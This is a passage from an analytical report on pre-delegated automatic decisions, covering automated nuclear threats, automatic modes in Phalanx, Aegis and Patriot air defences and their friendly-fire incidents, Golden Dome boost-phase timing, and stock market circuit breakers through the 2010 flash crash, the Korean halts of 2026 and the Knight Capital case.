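In the surveys' scenarios, intelligence agencies reported that the automated system was real and switched on. This left out the hardest problem in making an automated threat, which is getting another government to believe it. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that if automated threats work, states have a reason to bluff about them and gain the advantage without the risk. Leaders also dislike giving up control, which makes a claim to have automated the decision less plausible.

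They argue that a threat can still work if the other side thinks there is a reasonable chance that the machine exists. Uncertainty might still weaken the effect. If certainty about the machine adds 12.3 points to the expected chance of nuclear use, as in the first survey, then a 30 per cent belief in it might add roughly 0.3 × 12.3, or 3.7 points. The true effect could be smaller if doubts about the machine led people to doubt the rest of the threat.

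A state could try to prove its claim by testing the system or by staking its leader's reputation on public statements. A test could show that the system was able to launch a missile, but not that its owners had no way to stop it. It might not even show that the system could launch a missile, since the Soviet test of Perimeter in 1984 looked like an ordinary missile test to American intelligence. The state is unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it, and inspectors would still need to know that this was the program connected to the missiles.

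Whether the system has an override is especially hard to verify. The enemy knows that a leader has good reason to keep an off switch secretly while denying that it exists. If it assumes he has kept one, it may take the action that triggers retaliation, expecting him to use the switch, which would be disastrous if he was telling the truth.

Schwartz and Horowitz want nuclear-armed states to agree not to automate launches and to write the ban into their own laws, though they concede that compliance might be impossible to verify. They also recommend making nuclear forces better able to survive a first strike, because a state confident that it can retaliate has less reason to automate. For North Korea, that would mean an arsenal that is harder to destroy, and much of South Korea's defence planning is meant to prevent that.

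## Automatic modes in air and missile defence

Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire on their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) gives three American examples of weapon systems that can do this: the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile batteries. Under defined conditions, all three can select and attack targets without a person firing each shot.

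The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traces this automation to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the threat of atomic bombers. In the late 1950s, a computer network called SAGE began turning radar reports into tracks and showing operators which defences were within range (CNAS, 2021). The operators still gave the order to fire. Aegis was developed later to protect aircraft carriers from large raids of Soviet anti-ship missiles, as Rear Admiral Tom Druggan explained in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*.

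### How many seconds a ship has

A missile skimming the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is quite close. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly, so a radar h metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at k metres from a distance of about

4.12 × (√h + √k) kilometres

A radar at a height of 20 metres can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from at most about 27.6 kilometres away. A missile flying just below the speed of sound, at 300 metres per second, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and a supersonic one at 700 metres per second covers it in 39 seconds.

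The crew can't spend all that time deciding. Suppose the radar needs ten seconds to establish a track, and the crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to 5 km away | 75 s | 32 s |
| Minus the interceptor's flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Minus detection and tracking | 10 s | 10 s |
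| Left for a decision | 60 s | 17 s |

An alert officer could deal with one slow missile in a minute. If four fast missiles arrive together, he has about four seconds for each and no time for a second shot after a miss. A radar aircraft overhead can detect missiles from further away and give earlier warning if its radar is working.

Phalanx is the last defence if the interceptors fail. Its effective range is roughly 1.5 kilometres, which a missile covers in two to five seconds. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile of the ship.

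Leaving an automatic system off also carries risks. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx was on standby.

### Modes and doctrine statements

All three systems let the crew choose how much to delegate. The Aegis settings below are taken from Scharre's *Army of None*, a history of autonomous weapons.

| System | Setting | What a person does |
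|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Manual | Presses the button to fire |
| Phalanx | Automatic | Can order it to hold fire |
| Aegis | Manual | Controls the engagement directly |
| Aegis | Semi-automatic | Decides whether to fire, after the system has worked out how |
| Aegis | Automatic | Must still act before a missile leaves, despite the name |
| Aegis | Auto-special | Can stop the system, which otherwise fires by itself |
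| Patriot | Semi-automatic | Approves each engagement |
| Patriot | Automatic | Can veto an engagement |

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, is the simplest of these systems. Its radar detects fast objects heading for the ship but doesn't distinguish friendly ones from hostile ones. In February 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in an automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of metal meant to confuse an incoming missile. The gun fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with several rounds.

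Aegis can be more selective because its crew writes rules for it, called doctrine statements, before a fight. Each rule combines conditions such as speed, height, direction and identity with a response. The real ones are secret, but an invented pair could work like this:

- If a track is approaching faster than 250 metres per second, below 50 metres, and gives no friendly identification, fire automatically.
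- If a track is approaching above 1,000 metres and gives no friendly identification, alert the crew and wait for consent.

The crew can therefore let the system decide whether to fire on sea-skimming missiles, while making that decision themselves for anything that might be an aircraft. Scharre describes crews testing their statements in advance and activating different ones as the threat changes. A separate fire-inhibit switch prevents any launch until someone turns a key.

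A doctrine statement is a precise form of pre-delegation because the captain sets the trigger, the response and the override beforehand. But the system applies the rule to sensor data, which can be wrong. For example, if the identification equipment fails, every friendly aircraft meets the condition "gives no friendly identification".

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. But the batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

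The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed a missile coming towards them. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war, but its crews could defend themselves against such missiles. The crew queried the target through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which asks an aircraft for a coded response, and got no reply.

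According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry found that the system's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad. It also found that the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew without a full picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

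On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, the launchers were on standby, a precaution adopted after the loss of the Tornado. When an incoming missile appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", expecting to decide afterwards whether to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The time available hardly mattered, because nobody realised that the officer's order would make the battery fire.

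*PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) cites Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a battery, who said operators had already seen missiles that didn't exist and friendly aircraft labelled as ballistic missiles. According to the same report, three of Patriot's twelve attacks were on friendly targets. The Defense Science Board counts two such attacks, plus a third incident in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy one.

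The board found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the thirty days in which Patriot faced nine missiles. If the system had mislabelled one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. With 400 real missiles, the same error rate would have made only 1 per cent of the warnings wrong.

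The board wanted operators to have more control and better information. IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Batteries were also poorly connected to other forces. MIT Technology Review notes that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft and could, in theory, have told them to hold fire.

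John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had long worked on Patriot, doubted that putting a person in charge would be enough. In CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that designers automated tasks without thinking enough about what this left people to do. The crews the Army then assigned to supervise the system had been drilled in routines and lacked the experience to question it. This explains the Tornado's loss better than automation alone does, because the crew made the final decision and still followed the system's mistake. The crew expected the machine to be right, so an extra approval button would have changed little.

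### The Vincennes

People can also make fatal mistakes when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.

Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but members of the crew told the captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards them. The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted the crew's reading of the data. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he relied heavily on what others called out. Captains in the Gulf also knew from the attack on the Stark a year earlier what could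 happen if they waited.

A well-written doctrine statement for sea-skimming missiles would not have applied to an airliner climbing past 10,000 feet. This is a good argument for fixed rules, which are unaffected by panic or by what a crew expects to hear. But the Tornado was shot down because it happened to fit a rule. The Vincennes case therefore supports automation only where the sensors are sound and the rule's conditions exclude harmless aircraft, and people have to ensure both before the fighting starts.

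### Recent cases in the Red Sea and the Gulf

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third aircraft but didn't fire at it.

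The captain, not an automatic system, decided to shoot, but faulty systems had left him with a poor picture of what was in the air. The Gettysburg crew thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. Operators had tagged the two jets as "unknown", and the crew took the first for a Houthi anti-ship missile. IFF had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks, and Link 16, the data network connecting ships and jets, had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that those on watch did not know IFF wasn't working.

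Other protections failed at the same time. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead had radar problems. People ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. After someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the watch officer gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. The summary doesn't mention the equipment, but Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships too and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis faults. A better-trained crew might have noticed that IFF had failed, but people are less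 likely to catch a machine's errors when they rely on the same faulty data.

Automation had less to do with the other well-documented cases, as far as the evidence goes:

- In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at a drone over the Red Sea and missed. The drone was reportedly an American Reaper. The crew had first asked allies whether it was theirs, which points to a deliberate human decision.
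- Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggested a ground battery. But AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired the missiles. If so, a pilot rather than an automatic battery was responsible. Iranian airmen later claimed that their own raid had caused the confusion, as Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports.
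- An American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). This is a preliminary finding. The military has not released the full circumstances, Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, notes, so the part played by automation is unknown.

### Why defence tolerates delegation better than retaliation

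Under the simple inequality for when to delegate, the case for automating defensive fire is strong. Responding quickly can save a ship and its crew who might be lost if the response came late, whereas retaliation cannot save them. People are also very likely to respond too late when they have only seconds. Many false alarms do little harm, since a missile fired at a bird or a radar ghost over empty sea falls into the water and wastes some money.

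Unlike nuclear planners, navies can also measure the error rate. A crew can run the automatic mode for months with the weapons disabled and count how often it would have fired at ordinary traffic.

This advantage shrinks quickly when friendly or civilian aircraft share the sky, because a false alarm may kill hundreds of people. Limiting automatic fire to heavy raids could reduce this risk, but only if someone recognises the raid in time to switch the mode on and remembers to switch it off when aircraft return. On the night the Gettysburg fired, the Houthi response came earlier than the crew had expected, and the jets were flying home while the crew was looking for missiles.

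A defensive shot can also have consequences far beyond the ship or battery that fires it, as with the nuclear air defence missiles of Eisenhower's time. Interceptors in space would pose the same problem, even without nuclear warheads.

### Shooting down missiles from space

In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome. According to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), his order called for "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept". These would hit a missile while its engines are still burning, when its bright exhaust makes it easy to see and before it can release its warheads.

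The boost phase of an intercontinental missile lasts three to five minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The study's timetable for two North Korean missiles shows how little of that is available for a decision:

| Seconds after launch | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors first detect the missile | about 45 | about 30 |
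| The defence can calculate where to aim | about 65 | about 45 |
| Last useful interception, to protect all the mainland states | about 260 | about 145 |

The study assumes that the defence fires "almost automatically" as soon as it knows where to aim, with no decision time. Decision time means any extra seconds for checking whether the object is really an intercontinental missile and whether the defence's own systems are working properly. Thirty seconds of checking would cut the reach of fast interceptors fired from ships or aircraft by about 120 kilometres against the Hwasong-15 and 135 against the Hwasong-18.

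A space-based defence would need more satellites if it paused for a human check. Interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so most are in the wrong place when a missile goes up. By the study's estimate, a defence with no decision time would need at least 400 interceptors to stop one Hwasong-15 and 1,600 to stop one Hwasong-18. The area each interceptor covers grows with the square of its flight time. In a rough calculation, a 30-second pause against the Hwasong-18 would cut that time from 100 seconds to 70 and the area by about half, so the defence would need around 3,300 interceptors instead of 1,600. Against the Hwasong-15, it would need about 560 instead of 400.

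That matters because the programme's future depends on cost. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has said that the Pentagon won't produce boost-phase interceptors for space unless they are "affordable and scalable", according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*. In August 2026 companies were still competing over the interceptors, and the Pentagon had not decided to produce them. Allowing any time for human judgement would make Guetlein's condition harder to meet.

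Guetlein has also said that operators should be able to choose how much automation Golden Dome uses, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. He expects them to move towards full automation as a fight speeds up. This could work for defences that attack warheads later in flight, a phase that lasts 20 to 30 minutes. But by the American Physical Society's figures, settings that wait for a person would be of little use for boost-phase interceptors. Better sensors and machine learning might provide some more time, according to the society's study, but nobody has yet worked out how much.

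People would then make their decision before any launch, by choosing whether to switch the system on. A mistake could be serious, because interceptors aimed at a North Korean missile would often have to hit it over China, and those that missed would fall in China or Russia. North Korea could also launch decoy rockets to draw fire. If commanders left the system on all the time, it would have to distinguish an attack from a test or a satellite launch within about 20 seconds of detecting the rocket. If they switched it on only in a crisis, it would not protect against a surprise attack.

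## Stock market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker only halts trading, whereas a warship's automatic modes fire weapons. The halt starts when prices move by a set amount, and it gives traders a few minutes to find out what has happened and decide what to do. A needless halt usually does little harm, but everyone knows the trigger beforehand, so traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts.

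### From the 1987 crash to fixed rules

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6 per cent. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) traced much of the selling to portfolio insurance. To limit its losses, a fund using this strategy follows a formula that makes it sell as the market falls, usually through share index futures. This can work for one fund, but in 1987 many funds used similar formulas, and each fund's sales pushed prices down far enough to make the others sell more. Three portfolio insurers sold nearly $2 billion of shares that day, and three sold futures equivalent to $2.8 billion. Other traders expected these sales and sold first.

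The funds had relied on what the task force called an "illusion of liquidity". Liquidity is the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much. Each fund could reasonably expect to find buyers for the shares it held, but there were not enough buyers if all the funds sold at once.

Portfolio insurance was also a decision made in advance, so the first circuit breakers were automatic rules for interrupting other automatic rules. The task force wanted them to cover shares, futures and options together, because the three behaved as one market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, also saw a need for "pre-planned circuit breakers" (SEC, 1988). Without a plan, exchanges that ran out of buyers might have closed at different times. Gould (1988), then a senior Treasury official, warned that narrow limits that often shut the market would be a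 "self-defeating" cure.

The exchanges set their first triggers at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow. In 1988 a fall of 250 points was roughly 12 per cent. By 1996 the index had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.1 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*, though neither halt had been used. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, which soon also proved too low.

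The first halt came at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, when the Dow had fallen by 350 points, or 4.54 per cent. The index had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed at 3:06, and within 24 minutes the Dow reached the second trigger, which closed the market half an hour early. The next day the Dow rose by 4.71 per cent. *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a report by SEC staff, found little sign of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. It also suggested that fear of an early close might have sped up the second fall.

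The rule had no expiry date, and as the index rose, smaller percentage falls could trigger it. Eventually a fall of 4.5 per cent was enough to stop the market, although nobody had ever decided that it should be.

### The market-wide rules today

The present triggers are percentages of the previous day's close of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. They are set out in *Stock market circuit breakers*, an official guide for investors. If the index closed at 7,000 yesterday, today's rules are:

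| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 6,090 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | 5,600 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

If the index drops to 6,510 at 11:00, trading stops across the country until 11:15. Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?* explains that each threshold works only once a day, so if the index recovers and falls to 6,510 again, trading does not stop. The next halt would come at 6,090. The 3:25 cut-off lets the market close normally after a late fall, as the SEC's staff had wanted after 1997.

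Share index futures also trade at night, when the share market is shut. Their prices cannot move more than 7 per cent overnight, and a move of more than 3.5 per cent within an hour pauses trading for two minutes, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*.

The official reason for circuit breakers is to give people time. IFLR quotes Stacey Cunningham, then president of the New York Stock Exchange, as writing that a pause lets investors "absorb information" and better understand what is happening. Fifteen minutes is long enough for that. A five-second pause in May 2010 also seems to have helped, although it was probably too short for most people to absorb much information.

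### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the futures regulator, reconstructed that afternoon in a joint report published in September 2010. Markets were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its share holdings. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours.

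The program wrongly treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first and then began selling them. Soon they were mostly trading with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though very few real buyers were left.

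The last part of the fall was too quick for anyone to stop by hand. Duffy (2010), the head of CME Group, told the Senate that the futures dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts. Those contracts were worth about $58 million, and selling them lowered the price by roughly 1.2 per cent. The price fell the final six points in five milliseconds as it set off stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price reaches a given level. Each batch of stop orders could push the price down far enough to set off the next.

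At 2:45:28 an automatic rule called Stop Logic paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the best offer to buy was at 1,056.50, and the price rose by more than 40 points within about three minutes, according to CME Group. The mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the end of its selling didn't cause the recovery. One case can't show whether buyers would have come back without the pause, but the timing fits CME's explanation that the pause gave other orders time to arrive before more stop orders were triggered.

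The rule did not depend on anyone knowing the cause of the crash, which people still dispute. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. A control inside the mutual fund company could have stopped the company's own program, but would not have affected Sarao's orders or anyone's stop orders.

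Individual shares had no such protection. The market-wide breaker at the time required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, which lost a little over 9 per cent at its worst, so it did not trigger. Many of the firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares withdrew, partly because their own systems had paused in response to the unusual price movements. Orders to sell at the best available price were then filled at placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, some as low as a penny. Other shares traded at up to $100,000. This disorder continued for several more minutes while the futures were recovering.

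Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. No missile battery can undo its response afterwards in this way. The override was crude, though, because the exchanges chose the 60 per cent cut-off after the event, and sales at half price stood.

### Price bands, and the morning they backfired

CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require a pause like its own in the share markets. The SEC had already approved five-minute halts in individual shares that June, but a halt began only after a trade at an extreme price, so a mistaken trade could trigger one. The SEC replaced these halts with "limit up-limit down" bands, which prevent trades at extreme prices (SEC, *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*).

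If a large company's share has averaged $100 over the past five minutes, it normally cannot trade below $95 or above $105, a band of 5 per cent either side. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The band doubles to 10 per cent for the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

The band moves with the average price, so sudden jumps trigger a pause but gradual slides do not. A share falling steadily by 1 per cent a minute would be only about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average, and could lose a fifth of its value without a pause. This makes sense if the purpose is to prevent trades at prices caused by errors or a lack of buyers, since a steady fall suggests that buyers are still there.

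On the morning of 24 August 2015, the bands themselves caused problems. Share prices fell sharply at the opening after heavy losses in China, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 securities. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade as a single share. Normally, if such a fund becomes cheaper than its contents, professional traders buy the fund and sell the contents until the prices match. They can do this only if they know what the contents are worth and can trade both.

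That morning, some of the shares the funds held had not started trading or were paused. Traders could not value the funds confidently, so many held back from trading. With few buyers left, the funds fell further, hit their own bands and paused, which made it even harder to bring their prices into line with the value of their holdings. Some funds that held ordinary large companies briefly lost over 30 per cent, several times as much as those companies' shares.

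Each halt was defensible on its own, but together the halts removed the information that traders needed to correct the prices. The 1988 task force had made the same point about shares and futures when it insisted that circuit breakers should cover related markets together. Exchanges have since changed how they reopen paused securities, but any rule triggered by the price of one security can still cause problems for another.

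### Racing to sell before the halt

China is the clearest example of how traders may rush to sell when they see a halt coming. Its market-wide breaker took effect on 4 January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both triggers on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within a quarter of an hour of opening, and when trading resumed it reached 7 per cent in a couple of minutes. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

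China's two triggers were too close together. Anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would lock them in until the next day, whereas American sellers have another 6 points before a second halt. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed the adjustment of prices and contributed to volatility. Investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including weak economic news and a falling currency, so the breaker can't explain the whole decline.

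Economists call this pull towards the trigger the "magnet effect". It resembles the reciprocal fear that Schelling described, because an investor who would rather hold may sell if he expects others to sell first. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares such falls to bank runs and describes breakers, the standard tool for containing them, as "ill-understood and understudied".

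The effect can appear without a panic. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors know the trigger and plan for it. Optimists borrow to hold extra shares, which is safe enough while they can sell quickly if prices fall. They can't sell during a halt, so they sell shares beforehand to reduce their borrowing. More pessimistic investors will buy those shares only at a lower price. As the market nears the trigger, the price therefore reacts increasingly strongly to bad news, and trading surges.

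Higher volatility makes a halt more likely even if it doesn't make prices any more likely to fall than to rise. If prices move at random, the chance of touching a trigger within a given time is roughly

2 × [1 − Φ(d / σ)]

Here d is the distance to the trigger, σ is the standard deviation of price changes over that time, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the index is 1 percentage point above the trigger with an hour left. If σ is 1 point, the chance of a halt is about 32 per cent. If fear of the halt doubles σ to 2 points, the chance rises to 62 per cent.

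The magnet effect is hard to prove because a market that has already fallen by 6 per cent has a good chance of reaching 7 without it. Researchers must therefore estimate what would have happened without the rule. Chen and colleagues report that their data support the model's predictions. The SEC's staff found mixed evidence for the first halt of 1997 and thought the second might have had a magnet effect. Firms running quantitative trading programs told the staff that the approaching halt had not affected their orders, because nobody had built it into the models. A program written today could easily include it.

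If there is a magnet effect, the number of false triggers (f in the inequality for when delegation is worthwhile) depends partly on the rule itself, since some halts happen only because traders expect them. A secret trigger would avoid this, but exchanges could hardly coordinate a halt that their members did not know about, and traders would guess at the level anyway.

Chen and colleagues don't conclude that breakers always do harm. According to an earlier summary of their paper, in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023), the overall effect depends on why people trade. A halt does more damage if people trade mainly to share risk, and may help if irrational speculation is driving prices.

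### The halts of March 2020

The best test of the American circuit breakers came during the Covid pandemic, when falls in the S&P 500 triggered the 7 per cent halt four times in eight trading days.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | down 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | down 12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | down 5.2% |

The index never reached the 13 per cent trigger, although it came close on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market without causing harm. It recommended keeping the thresholds.

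The exchanges were judging their own rule, and the evidence is more mixed than their verdict suggests. On three of the four days, the index ended below the level at which trading had stopped. The halts are meant to keep trading orderly, not to hold prices up, so these further falls don't show that they failed. Their success has to be judged by how orderly trading was afterwards. The Federal Reserve was also cutting interest rates and buying bonds on a huge scale that month, so the calmer market that followed can't be credited to the breakers alone.

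Those days are also a poor test of the magnet effect, because three of the halts came within about five minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left little time for a race to sell. According to MIT Sloan, Hui Chen also questioned whether it was necessary "to pause the market so frequently" during what he called a major fundamental shock. If shares are worth less because the economy is closing down, a halt only delays the fall in prices.

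### Ten halts in a year

In April 2025, heavy selling after Donald Trump's tariff announcement revived talk of a trading halt in the United States, as Money's *Could Automatic Trading Halts Stop a Stock Market Crash?* reported. The S&P 500 fell 6 per cent on its worst day, which was not enough to trigger a halt. South Korea has had far more experience with such halts.

Korea's circuit breaker is triggered by market falls of 8, 15 and 20 per cent. The first two triggers stop trading for 20 minutes, after which there is a ten-minute auction at a single price. The third closes the market. An earlier stage, the "sidecar", suspends program trading for five minutes. For the main KOSPI index, a sell-side sidecar begins when futures on its 200 leading shares have been down at least 5 per cent for a minute.

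On 28 July 2026 the KOSPI's first trigger was about 6,215, based on the previous close of 6,755.75. The index opened 5.26 per cent lower, and the sidecar came into force early in the session. By 10:16 a.m. the index had fallen to 6,212.26, and after it had spent a minute below the trigger, the breaker halted trading, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The breaker halted trading again the next day, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

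The halt on 6 November came three minutes after the opening and was the exchange's tenth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). On 23 November the exchange activated the sidecar for the second session running, with the index at 4,211 (The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026)). That was about a third lower than at the July halt. Investors had been revaluing AI companies and chip makers for months, and a series of 20-minute pauses was unlikely to stop them.

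Ten halts in a year looks like the frequent shutdowns Gould warned about. Percentage triggers solved the problem of a rising index, but an 8 per cent fall is much less unusual in a market that has become this volatile. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, proposes tying halts to a set level of volatility instead of a price, which weakens the magnet effect in its model. But ordinary investors would find a volatility trigger harder to follow, and the exchange would still have to choose a level and revise it as conditions changed.

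### Rules that force sales

Some automatic rules do the opposite of a circuit breaker and sell as prices fall. Crypto exchanges use them to protect themselves when customers trade with borrowed money. A customer who puts down $1,000 can take a $10,000 position in bitcoin, and a 10 per cent fall would wipe out the deposit. The exchange's software closes the position a little before that. This is prudent for a single customer, because otherwise someone else would have to cover any loss beyond the deposit.

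When many customers have borrowed, each forced sale can cause the next, as with portfolio insurance in 1987. If an outside shock lowers the price by s per cent, and each 1 per cent fall forces enough sales to lower it by another r per cent, the total fall is

s / (1 − r), as long as r is below 1

Suppose each 1 per cent fall forces investors to sell $300 million of shares bought with borrowed money, and each $100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.2 per cent. Each 1 per cent fall then causes a further fall of r = 0.6 per cent, and the successive falls turn a 4 per cent shock into a 10 per cent fall. If half the buyers withdraw, so that the same sales move the price twice as far, r becomes 1.2 and each fall causes a larger one. The price then keeps falling until investors have no more of these shares to sell or new buyers appear.

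On 10 October 2025 Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Over about a day, crypto exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions, the largest such episode on record according to the data firm CoinGlass. Bitcoin fell by more than 10 per cent and many smaller coins fell by far more. Some exchanges ran short of buyers for the positions they were closing and reduced other customers' profitable positions to balance their books.

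A halt might have lowered r by giving buyers time to arrive, as the five-second pause seems to have done in 2010. But crypto trades around the clock on many exchanges in different countries, and no authority can halt them all. If one exchange halts trading, its customers can sell elsewhere, while the exchange still holds loans against collateral whose price is falling.

The forced sales also depended on prices that could be wrong. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, valued some customers' collateral at prices from its own trading. USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents there while staying close to a dollar on other markets. The software closed positions that would have been safe at the prices on other markets, and Binance later compensated customers with about $283 million.

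## Kill switches at trading firms: Knight Capital and Citigroup

A market-wide halt responds to falling prices, so it may not stop a single firm whose software is trading by mistake. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a large American broker, built up positions worth billions of dollars in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. A firm can guard against this with automatic limits, which reject any order that breaks a preset rule, and a kill switch, which cancels the firm's orders once somebody decides to use it. Knight lacked adequate limits at the point where it sent orders to the market, and it had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

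### An old program on one server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. Its router, a program called SMARS, took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the original. Knight wrote new code for the router so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was due to start on 1 August. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years:

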